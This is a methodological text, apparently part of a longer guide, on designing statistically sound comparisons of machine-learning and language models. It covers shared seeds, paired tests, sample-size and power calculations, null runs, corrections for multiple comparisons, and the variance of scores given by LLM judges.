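Both policies earn 8 on average. A's profit has a variance of 4 and B's has a variance of 1. The difference between their profits has a variance of 5 if each policy gets its own weather, and 9 if both get the same weather. Giving B the opposite weather from A would reduce the variance to 1, and each policy would still get sun half the time. Glasserman and Yao therefore warn against reducing the method to using the same seeds in both simulations.

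This also happens in less contrived simulations. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) reports a typical inventory model in which shared draws produced a negative correlation and increased the variance. Giving each random input its own stream was usually, but not always, the best design there. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* also considers designs that use opposite draws. It finds that no design is always best and suggests choosing one after some pilot runs.

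### Two studies of learning agents

Sharma's simulated economy is a case where sharing seeds worked very well. The seed controlled the starting conditions, the events in the economy and the randomness in learning. Sharma trained the government with three different goals, using 22 seeds with and without a basic income each time. The results for wealth inequality, on the Gini scale, were:

| Government's goal | Correlation across seeds | Paired 95% interval for the change | Unpaired 95% interval |
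|---|---|---|---|
| High output | 0.68 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| High output and equality | 0.96 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Equality | 0.91 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |

For two of the goals, only the paired interval excluded zero. When the goal was output alone, even the paired interval included zero. For output per person, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99.

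If the two variants' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.68, paired runs estimate the difference between the variants as precisely as about three times as many unpaired runs. With a correlation of 0.99, matching that precision would take about a hundred times as many unpaired runs.

Sharma suggests that the government learns one of a few distinct tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income adjusts the regime without replacing it. In support of this, adding a basic income under the same seed typically changed output by less than 15% of the typical difference between seeds. For wealth inequality, the change was 50% to 70% of that difference.

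The study covers one simulator and one type of intervention. The basic income added a single number to the government's choices and left the learning algorithm unchanged, which is a favourable case for shared seeds.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared variants that were less alike. One agent used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and the other used a simpler network with no memory. Both trained in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, where each agent could see only the area just in front of it and had 32 steps to pick up a red ball. They trained on the same 30 seeds, which set their initial weights, the order of the training maps and their exploration.

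On 64 test maps, the agent with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the other agent 58.9%. The paired gap was 25.1 percentage points, with an interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The agent with memory was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on the remaining one.

Sharing seeds seems to have added almost nothing to this precision. The agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, so with independent seeds the difference would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12.0 points. The paired interval implies about 12.2, so the correlation between the agents' scores was close to zero. This is not very surprising, because the LSTM agent had about four times as many weights, so the seed couldn't give both agents the same initial weights, and agents that act differently soon receive different observations.

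Reveron-Fonseca also separated three sources of noise: the training seed, the map, and the random choice of actions during the test. To measure the last, Reveron-Fonseca had every trained agent play the test maps three more times. This evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance in the paired gap across seeds. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between training runs, which repeated tests can't remove. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% probability would take 43 seeds with one test per agent, or 36 with three.

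The study also used another common measure, which counted a task as "acquired" if an agent's success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. This yes-or-no result was 76% evaluation noise, and replaying the saved agents changed it for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often agents acquire the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in final success.

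The number of maps also matters for a claim about new maps. With the same 64 test maps, estimating the gap to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for a claim about only those maps, but 178 for a claim about maps in general.

The 25-point gap was real, but most of it wasn't due to remembering what the agent had seen. In a second set of experiments, a memoryless agent of the same size as the LSTM got one extra input, the current time step. It reached 91.7% on new maps, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM. Knowing the time helps because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks as they pass. The LSTM could keep count, and the original memoryless agent couldn't. More shared seeds would have measured the gap more precisely without revealing this. (The study covers one task, one learning algorithm and small networks.)

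### What pairing costs with few seeds

Sharma writes that when the correlation is zero, pairing gives the same result as independent evaluation "without loss of efficiency". This is true of the estimate's variance but not of its confidence interval.

With only a few runs, the tester has little data for estimating the spread, so the interval uses a critical value from Student's *t* distribution, which is larger than the usual 1.96. The value depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. With *n* seeds per variant, an unpaired analysis that assumes equal variances has 2(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom. A paired analysis has only *n* − 1, because it reduces the 2*n* scores to *n* differences.

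With three seeds, pairing raises the critical value from 2.78 to 4.30. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point and the correlation is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.82 to 0.58 points, but the higher critical value widens the interval from ±2.3 to ±2.5 points. If the correlation is zero, the paired interval is ±3.5 points.

Taking the estimated spreads to equal the true ones, pairing narrows the interval only if

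**ρ > 1 − (unpaired critical value / paired critical value)².**

| Seeds per variant | Unpaired critical value | Paired critical value | Correlation needed to narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 12.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.06 |

Sharma calculates statistical power from the normal curve, which doesn't account for this drawback. The omission hardly matters with 22 seeds, but many comparisons of language models use three or fewer.

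Permutation tests have a similar problem, because three paired differences have only eight possible combinations of signs. Even if B wins on all three seeds, the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

An unpaired analysis is often reasonable with so few seeds, especially if the effect is large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with two methods, using the same three seeds for each. Every run of one method beat every run of the other on all four measures, and an unpaired test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008.

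The tester should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterward would produce extra false positives.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe pairing as optional but highly recommended, and advise seeding every source of variation and reusing the seeds for both methods. They are too optimistic about its benefit, because they give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, when it should be √(σ_A² + σ_B²), and they treat lower variance as an automatic result of pairing, when it requires a positive correlation between the two methods' results.

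### How strongly seeds correlate in language models

Published measurements of this correlation are scarce for language models, and most of the evidence is indirect.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Varying either one alone therefore produced most of the spread.

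These figures give a rough idea of the correlation between runs. Fixing the data order removed 14% of the variance, so two runs that shared only their data order would have a correlation of about 0.14. For two runs that shared only their initial weights, it would be about 0.23. Five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the true correlations could be quite different. But if they are anywhere near this low, sharing only the data order or only the initial weights wouldn't justify a paired analysis with three seeds, or even five.

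Fine-tuning results are more mixed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tuned three fixed models (a parent and two versions with further training) on a set of language tasks with two seeds.

| Model | Score with seed 42 | Score with seed 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 68.95 | 69.32 |
| Partial strategy | 68.89 | 69.35 |
| Full strategy | 69.05 | 69.63 |

Changing the seed raised all three scores by 0.37 to 0.58 points, more than the gap between the full strategy and the parent under either seed. A tester who gave the parent seed 44 and the full strategy seed 42 would have ranked them in the wrong order. Two seeds are too few to estimate the correlation between the variants' scores, but here the scores did move together.

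*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) lists scores for GPT-2 models fine-tuned on altered text with five seeds. One treatment strengthened a grammatical preference and another weakened it. Across seeds, the listed scores have a correlation of about 0.55 between the strengthening treatment and the control, and about −0.97 between the two treatments. The negative correlation would nearly double the variance of a comparison between the two treatments, relative to using independent seeds. Some seeds seem to have made fine-tuning more effective in general, which pushed the two treatments' scores further apart.

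With five seeds, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about −0.6 to 0.97. A small pilot therefore can't show whether pairing will help unless the correlation is very strong.

A high correlation between variants trained with the same seeds would be valuable where training noise is large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the data order and the initial values of some trainable add-on weights. The variance between these runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, so a paper that reports one score per method accounts for only the smaller source of noise.

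Measurements are hardest to find for reinforcement learning of language models. *FlowCred* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to train a language model to write prompts for a video generator. At each training step, the generator makes videos from four candidate prompts using the same four seeds, so that no prompt looks better just because it got luckier seeds. This reduces noise within one training run, but it doesn't show whether two separate runs with the same seed would do well or badly together.

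### Starting from the same checkpoint

A more promising option is to train one model up to a certain point, save a checkpoint, and continue from it separately with each method. The variants then share the result of all earlier training, including any random effects that the seed doesn't control.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this works better than reusing a seed number. The researchers gave 1-billion-parameter models the same safety training, then measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 prompts. They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed.

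| What two models shared, besides the pretraining data | Correlation of their refusal rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The pretrained checkpoint | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| Neither | 0.814 |

Sharing the seed produced only a small part of the similarity that sharing the checkpoint did. In a separate test, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

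These are correlations across prompts, and they are high partly because some prompts are harder for every model to refuse. The variance formula for training runs instead uses the correlation of overall scores across runs, which can be roughly estimated from Chang and colleagues' other results. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, and the seed of the later safety training for 19%. Among models with the same pretraining data, two that share a checkpoint would then have a correlation of about 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63. That is barely high enough to narrow an interval with three pairs, and the estimates behind it are very uncertain.

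Repeating a seed works poorly here because rounding in the graphics chips varies from run to run. Reveron-Fonseca's reruns on a laptop processor, by contrast, matched exactly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase of training, but that the effect diminishes rapidly as training continues. A difference between methods is also a disturbance, so runs of two methods that start from the same initial weights may soon have little in common, while runs that branch from a later checkpoint are likely to stay closer together.

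Suppose early training contributes a variance of 4 to the final score and later training contributes 1. With separate runs, the difference between the methods has a variance of 2 × 5 = 10. If each pair shares a checkpoint, and random variation in early training affects both methods equally, the variance is 2 × 1 = 2. The correlation between paired scores is 0.8, and with three pairs the interval shrinks from ±5.1 points to ±3.5, even though the paired interval uses a larger critical value. Sharing a checkpoint also saves compute, because early training runs only once per pair.

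Five pairs of training runs that all branch from one checkpoint show which method works better on that checkpoint, but the spread of their differences doesn't reflect how much the benefit varies between pretrained models. To support a claim about pretrained models in general, the tester should branch one pair from each of five separately trained checkpoints and analyse the five differences.

Branching can't test a change that has to be present from the start, such as a different architecture or a new way of setting the initial weights. For other changes, a late branch may not show benefits that build up over a long period of training. Testers still need full runs to measure how a method performs over the whole of training.

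## Choosing how many prompts and repeats to run

Some comparisons are too small to be worth running. For the checkpoints that scored 60% and 63% on 500 prompts, the measured gap typically has to reach 4.3 points to be significant. If B really is 3 points better, the result will be significant only 28% of the time, and the measured gap will then be at least 1.3 points too large.

A tester can work this out in advance from three quantities. The false-positive rate is how often a test finds a difference between two equally good variants, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference the test detects with that power, which is 6.1 points for the 500 prompts. Benchmark makers can publish this figure, and Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) include an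 analysis of minimum detectable effects in MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks.

### From the variance to the number of prompts

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is δ, the measured gap follows a normal curve centred on δ, and 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, that point has to sit at the 1.96 threshold, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(*V*/*N*), where *V* is the variance of the paired difference on one prompt and *N* is the number of prompts. Solving for *N* gives

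**N = (2.80)² × V / δ² = 7.85 × V / δ².**

Halving the gap to be detected therefore quadruples the number of prompts. For 90% power, 10.5 replaces 7.85.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. The variance of the difference is

0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.327,

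so the test needs 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.05², or 1,028 prompts. On average, the models would get different results on about 339 of them, with the better model winning 195 and the other 144.

The table gives approximate numbers of prompts for models that solve about 60%:

| True gap | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,060 | 750 | 450 | 150 |
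| 3 points | 2,900 | 2,100 | 1,260 | 420 |
| 2 points | 6,600 | 4,700 | 2,800 | 940 |
| 1 point | 26,400 | 18,800 | 11,300 | 3,800 |

Kotawala checked the formula by redrawing prompts from real results for three pairs of models. With the number of prompts given by the formula, McNemar's test found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials. With 20% fewer prompts, it did so in 69% to 72%.

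The variance estimate has to come from earlier results or a pilot. In Wang's tests, estimates were typically within 25% of the true value with 100 prompts and within 13% with 400. A 25% error in the variance changes the required number of prompts by 25%, so a small pilot calls for some extra prompts in the main run. Without a pilot, Wang's rule of thumb, *V* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*), gives a starting point.

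If the prompts come in groups, the tester should also multiply the required number of prompts by the design effect. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, with a gap of 6.6 points, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups raised Kotawala's requirement from 433 prompts to 13,621. The tester needs the larger number to make a claim that extends to new subjects, but not to make one about the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

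The gap δ should be the smallest one that would change a decision. With enough data, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, even 61% solved versus 60%. Wang points out that testers therefore need a separate standard for whether such a gap matters. Planning around a gap seen in an earlier study is risky because the gaps reported in statistically significant results tend to be too large.

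### Why p = 0.049 can mean half the prompts needed

Kotawala also compares the number of prompts in a benchmark with the number needed to detect a gap as large as the one measured. Two open-weight models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 prompts, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take 20,255 prompts, about twice as many as HellaSwag has.

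The ratio follows directly from the z-score:

**actual prompts / required prompts = (z / 2.80)².**

At p = 0.049, z is 1.97 and the ratio is about one half. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 prompts would give a significant result only about half the time, because the measured gap would be about as likely to fall below the significance threshold as above it.

For a single pair of models, the ratio adds no information to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It is a way of expressing how much larger the benchmark should have been. Reaching a ratio of 1 requires a p-value of about 0.005, so a ratio below 1 doesn't overturn a significant result or show that two models are equal. (Kotawala applies this measure to public leaderboards and finds many gaps that fall short.)

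### A calculator shortcut that halves the answer

Many power calculators handle only unpaired tests, and multiplying their answer by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing can give far too few prompts. Kotawala reports that for accuracies of 65% and 60%, a textbook formula, G*Power and R's pwr package each return 736 prompts per model. Multiplying by 0.7 (ρ = 0.3) gives 515, about half of the correct 1,028. With 515 prompts, the test would have about 51% power instead of 80%.

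The figure of 736 is too low because it accounts for the variance of only one score, and a difference contains the variance of two. Kotawala proves that the shortcut's answer approaches half the correct one as the two accuracies get closer.

The warning is useful, but the list of tools seems wrong. The standard formula for two independent groups, which R's pwr.2p.test uses, gives 1,471 per group. The figure of 736 comes from a one-group calculation, which compares a single score with a fixed target. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. Testers can check any calculator by entering 65% and 60%. If it returns about 736 per group, they should double the result before adjusting for the correlation.

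### Splitting a budget between prompts and repeats

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* allows for repeated answers in the sample-size formula by setting

**V = prompt variance + (A's output variance / K_A) + (B's output variance / K_B),**

where *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. In its example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures carry over the arithmetic slip noted earlier, and the corrected ones are 12.9 and 6.8. The same slip affects its estimate that detecting a 3-point gap without output noise takes 969 questions, which should be 727.

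Take a case where the paired difference has a prompt variance of 0.02 and an output variance of 0.16 (A's and B's combined). With 500 prompts and one answer each, the minimum detectable effect is

2.80 × √[(0.02 + 0.16) / 500] = 5.3 points.

With eight answers each, the output part falls to 0.02 and the minimum detectable effect to 2.5 points. This is a large improvement, but it takes 4,000 answers from each model. The same number of answers can do more if they are spread over more prompts:

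| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 8 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4.3 points |

With *T* answers per model in total, the number of prompts is *T*/*K*, and the squared standard error becomes

**(K × prompt variance + output variance) / T.**

Increasing *K* can only make this larger, because a repeated answer helps average out only the output noise, not both kinds of noise as a new prompt does. The loss from using two answers per prompt is small here, though, and two are enough to estimate the output variance.

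Repeats are the right choice when new prompts are unavailable or expensive. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 issues, and most people who use it can't add more. Wang estimates that for two closely related models on that benchmark, averaging 36 answers per prompt instead of using one would shrink the minimum detectable effect to about a quarter of its size. In the example above, unlimited repeats on 500 prompts would reduce the minimum detectable effect to 1.8 points, roughly the same as 4,000 prompts with one answer each. Repeats are also the right choice for a claim about one fixed set of prompts, because prompt noise doesn't affect such a claim.

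If writing a new prompt costs *c* times as much as getting one answer from each model, the best number of answers per prompt is

**K = √(c × output variance / prompt variance).**

With the variances above, *K* is 4 when *c* is 2, and 20 when *c* is 50. The number of answers sampled from each model can also differ. If the models' output variances are equal but B costs nine times as much to run, the most efficient split is three answers from A for every one from B.

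### How to make a null run

These calculations assume that the standard error is right and that the pipeline treats both variants alike. A null run tests both assumptions by comparing a variant with itself, so any difference comes from chance or from a fault.

The tester runs the model twice on the same prompts, with new random draws the second time, and runs the full analysis on both sets of results. Everything else should match the planned comparison, including the number of answers, the scoring program and any rule for choosing a checkpoint. If A and B will run on different servers, the two runs should too. The two sets of answers must be separate, because Wang notes that reusing one set for both sides compares some answers with themselves, which makes the estimated noise too small.

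One null run provides little evidence, but a tester with many repeated answers can divide them into several separate pairs of runs. On average, 20 independent null comparisons at the 5% level should produce one false positive, and they would produce four or more by chance less than 2% of the time.

| Result of the null runs | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Far more than 5% are significant | Something shifts many answers in one run together, such as a server fault |
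| Far fewer than 5% are significant | The analysis uses the unpaired formula |
| The second run usually scores higher | Cached results, or retries that only the second run gets |
| A count that should be zero isn't | The scoring rule turns random variation into events |

A null run uses the same prompts and trained weights throughout, so the spread of its results doesn't include prompt noise or training noise. That spread is too small for judging claims about new prompts or about a training method.

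### What an untrained model gained and lost

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used null runs to study self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for three rounds and counted the mathematics problems it gained and lost. They also ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy.

With one temperature-zero answer to each of 200 problems, the untrained copy appeared to lose nine problems and gain six. Most of these changes came from batching. Between two evaluations, 16 of the 200 results changed when 64 requests ran at once, but only four changed when requests ran one at a time. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and ignored small changes in success rate around 50%, the copy lost one problem and gained none.

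A second measure counted a problem as new ability if the original model failed it in all 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once in 128. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the untrained copy "gained" 7 of the 25 problems the original model had failed, or 28%. The copy solved each of the seven exactly once, so requiring two successes removed all the false gains and seemed to fix the measure.

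This fix depended on a single null run. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model anew at the start of each training experiment, so they already had eleven evaluations, or 110 ordered pairs, to compare. Across those pairs, the two-success rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the eligible problems, and on 13.6% for the worst pair. One version of self-training had scored 4.8% on this measure, which looked like a small gain over zero but was no better than the null. With only four evaluations, the estimated null could fall between 2.2% and 9.8%. Keeping it within 2 points of the estimate from all eleven took nine evaluations.

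They eventually pooled the eleven evaluations, giving 1,408 answers per problem, and tested whether each problem's success rate had risen. To check for false detections, they held out each evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model. None of these eleven null runs produced a detection, though that result is compatible with a false-detection rate of up to 24% per run. The same test found improvements on 36 of 60 problems for a model trained on a stronger model's answers, and on 19 for one trained on the majority vote among its own answers.

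The null also has to match the design of the real experiment. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the trained models had four checkpoints, but the first null run had two and gave four gains and five losses. A null with four checkpoints typically gave ten gains and eight losses. Majority-vote training produced 145 gains and 88 losses, well above either null, so the correction didn't change the conclusion here.

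Repeating the training changed one result. Xu and colleagues compared two self-training methods, with three seeds of each, on a shared subset of 175 problems. One method, STaR, trains on the model's answers that match the known solution, and the other trains on the majority vote.

| Method | Seed | Problems gained | Problems lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | +5.6 points |
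| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | +5.6 points |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | +6.9 points |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | +4.0 points |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | −2.8 points |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | −1.0 points |

If only the first seed had been run, majority-vote training would have looked beneficial and less destructive than STaR, but with either of the other two seeds it lost more problems than it gained. Comparing against an untrained copy couldn't have revealed this variation, because an untrained copy has no training noise. The right null comparison for a claim about training methods is between runs of the same method trained with different seeds.

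Null runs also fail to reveal faults that appear only when the variant changes. The model trained on a stronger model's answers began writing longer answers, and the share cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The scoring program counted these as failures, so the most effective method looked the most destructive. The null run didn't show this problem because the untrained copy's answers never grew longer. Tracking answer length at every checkpoint revealed it.

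In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues measured how often the majority-vote model refused harmful requests, using 50 prompts with four answers each. Three measurements of the same checkpoints gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second was statistically significant and would have suggested that training had weakened the model's safeguards. With 50 prompts, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it needs more prompts rather than more answers per prompt.

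### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction for several comparisons raises the number of prompts needed. Six comparisons require about 1.5 times as many prompts as one, and Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons require 2.1 times as many.

Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive but misses fewer real differences. With *m* tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the reported differences. It compares the *k*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, finds the largest *k* that passes, and accepts the *k* results with the smallest p-values.

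| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | **0.0125** | **0.020** |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | **0.0167** | **0.030** |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | **0.040** |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bold marks the tests that pass. Holm's method suits a report where one false claim would do serious harm, and it can always replace the Bonferroni correction. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, such as Xu and colleagues' search through 60 problems, where some false leads are tolerable. Either way, the tester should list the comparisons before seeing any p-values.

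### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

The highest score among several checkpoints is usually partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.1 points above the checkpoint's true level on average. Comparing that score with a baseline measured once would favour the method with ten checkpoints.

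The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and compare it with the baseline on another. With 1,000 prompts, a tester might use 300 to choose and 700 to compare, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 20% larger than comparing on all 1,000 would. Generating new answers to the same prompts is a weaker remedy, because it removes the luck in the answers but the chosen checkpoint may still happen to suit those prompts.

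A Bonferroni correction for ten checkpoints gives a valid test of whether the best-scoring checkpoint beats the baseline, but the estimated gap between them is still too large. Comparing the two again on fresh prompts gives a valid test and also corrects the estimate.

Both methods should also get the same number of checkpoints and the same rule for choosing which one to report. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on 1,163 problems, the model trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 55.0% to 61.0% after one round and fell to 54.6% after three. The tester needs to fix the rule in advance, because reporting the best checkpoint would show a gain of 6.0 points, while reporting the last would show a loss of 0.4.

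### Stopping when a result looks good

A tester who checks the p-value after every batch of prompts and stops once it falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The simplest correction is to set the number of prompts in advance and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the tester can plan five checks and stop at the first one with a p-value below 0.01. Pocock's method, designed for evenly spaced checks in clinical trials, relaxes this threshold to about 0.016.

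For unlimited checks, Kotawala uses a test that works like a series of bets. If two models are equally good, each discordant pair is a fair coin toss. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on which model will win the next one. Because the game is fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long it continues. The tester can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the gambler has 20. After *b* wins for B and *c* wins for A, the gambler's money is the average of

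**θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / (1/2)ᵇ⁺ᶜ**

over a range of possible values for θ, B's true chance of winning a discordant pair. Kotawala averages over the values from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, leaving out 0.5.

In the earlier example, where B won 40 discordant pairs and A won 20 among 500 prompts, McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.01. The gambler would have about 4.6 units after those 500 prompts. If the same pattern continued, the gambler would need about 750 prompts in total to reach 20 units.

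In Kotawala's simulations, this test produced false positives 3.5% and 4.3% of the time, below the 5% limit. It needed about twice as many prompts on average as a fixed-size test. The method suits a leaderboard or monitoring system that has no natural end, while a single planned comparison usually needs fewer prompts with a fixed-size test. The prompts should arrive in random order, since a benchmark sorted by subject could give B an early lead because B's best subject came first.

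## Comparing models with an AI judge

A program can't mark an essay or a piece of advice right or wrong. To compare models on such tasks, testers often use another language model as a judge. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the result depends partly on which judge they use.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time, and the tester subtracts model A's score from model B's on each prompt. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one or calls a tie. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, usually uses pointwise judging with scores from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) use pairwise judging to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model.

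### What to share and what to balance

Both variants need the same prompts, judge version, instructions, rating scale and reference answers (solutions the judge can consult). Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, more detailed instructions reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. If the judge graded A's answers with the short instructions and B's with the detailed ones, B would look worse even if its answers were just as good.

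Reusing old scores is also risky. Companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026, *Reliability without Validity*), so a tester who judged A in March and B in June should judge A's saved answers again alongside B's.

In pairwise judging, one answer has to come first, so the variants can't share a position. The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders.

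### A variance model for judged scores

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) splits each score into an overall average plus eight terms. A "system" here is a model with a particular prompt configuration.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on B − A with shared prompts and judges |
|---|---|---|
| System | How good the system's answers are overall | The difference to be measured |
| Prompt | How high answers to this prompt score in general | Cancels |
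| Judge | How lenient the judge is in general | Cancels |
| Prompt × judge | How lenient the judge is on this prompt | Cancels |
| System × prompt | How well this system suits this prompt | Shrinks with more prompts |
| System × judge | The judge's particular liking for this system | Shrinks only with more judges |
| System × prompt × judge | The judge's particular liking for this answer | Shrinks with more prompts or judges |
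| Repeat | Variation when the judge grades the same answer again | Shrinks with more prompts, judges or repeats |

With *P* prompts, *J* judges and *R* repeats, the noise in one system's average that doesn't cancel has variance

**V = σ²_sp / P + σ²_sj / J + σ²_spj / (PJ) + σ²_r / (PJR).**

The subscripts stand for system, prompt, judge and repeat. The difference between two systems has variance 2*V*, so it must exceed 1.96√(2*V*) to be significant at the 5% level. Anand calls this threshold the minimum detectable difference, but the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 times as large.

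### Why more prompts don't remove a judge's preference

Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to answers with bullet points, and variant B always uses them while variant A never does. B's average then includes the extra 0.3 points whether the test has 80 prompts or 8,000. Using the same judge for both variants cancels the judge's general leniency, which raises both scores, but it doesn't cancel a bonus that only B receives.

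In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench and grade one another. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, while the other four judges scored Gemini's higher by 0.11 to 0.19 points. A tester using only GPT-5.2 as the judge would have picked GPT-5.2 over Gemini, unlike a tester using any of the other four, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

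The paper also reports that judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score, but the choice of judge matters less in a paired comparison than this figure suggests. GPT-5.2's average score ranged from 7.91 to 9.71 depending on the judge, mostly because some judges scored every model more leniently. Its gap to Gemini varied much less, from −0.19 to +0.47.

Judges vary in whether they favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges of medical answers favoured their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither. Anand found that self-preference explained at most 4.8% of the system × judge variance, so keeping A and B off the judging panel is sensible but leaves most of that variance in place.

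Anand's figures for MT-Bench imply variances of about 0.29 for system × prompt, 0.27 for system × prompt × judge, 0.12 for repeats and only 0.03 for system × judge. The last is the smallest, but it soon dominates because the number of prompts doesn't divide it. Putting these variances into the formula gives the following thresholds on a 0–5 scale:

| Prompts | One judge | Three judges, each grading a third of the prompts | Three judges, each grading every prompt |
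|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The middle design costs no more than using one judge if the judges' prices are similar. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation, with the prompts shuffled first so that no judge gets all the questions on one subject. In a paired comparison, the same judge should grade both variants' answers to a given prompt so that differences in leniency between judges cancel.

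### How large the noise is

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from the three public benchmarks and a fourth set of prompts that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

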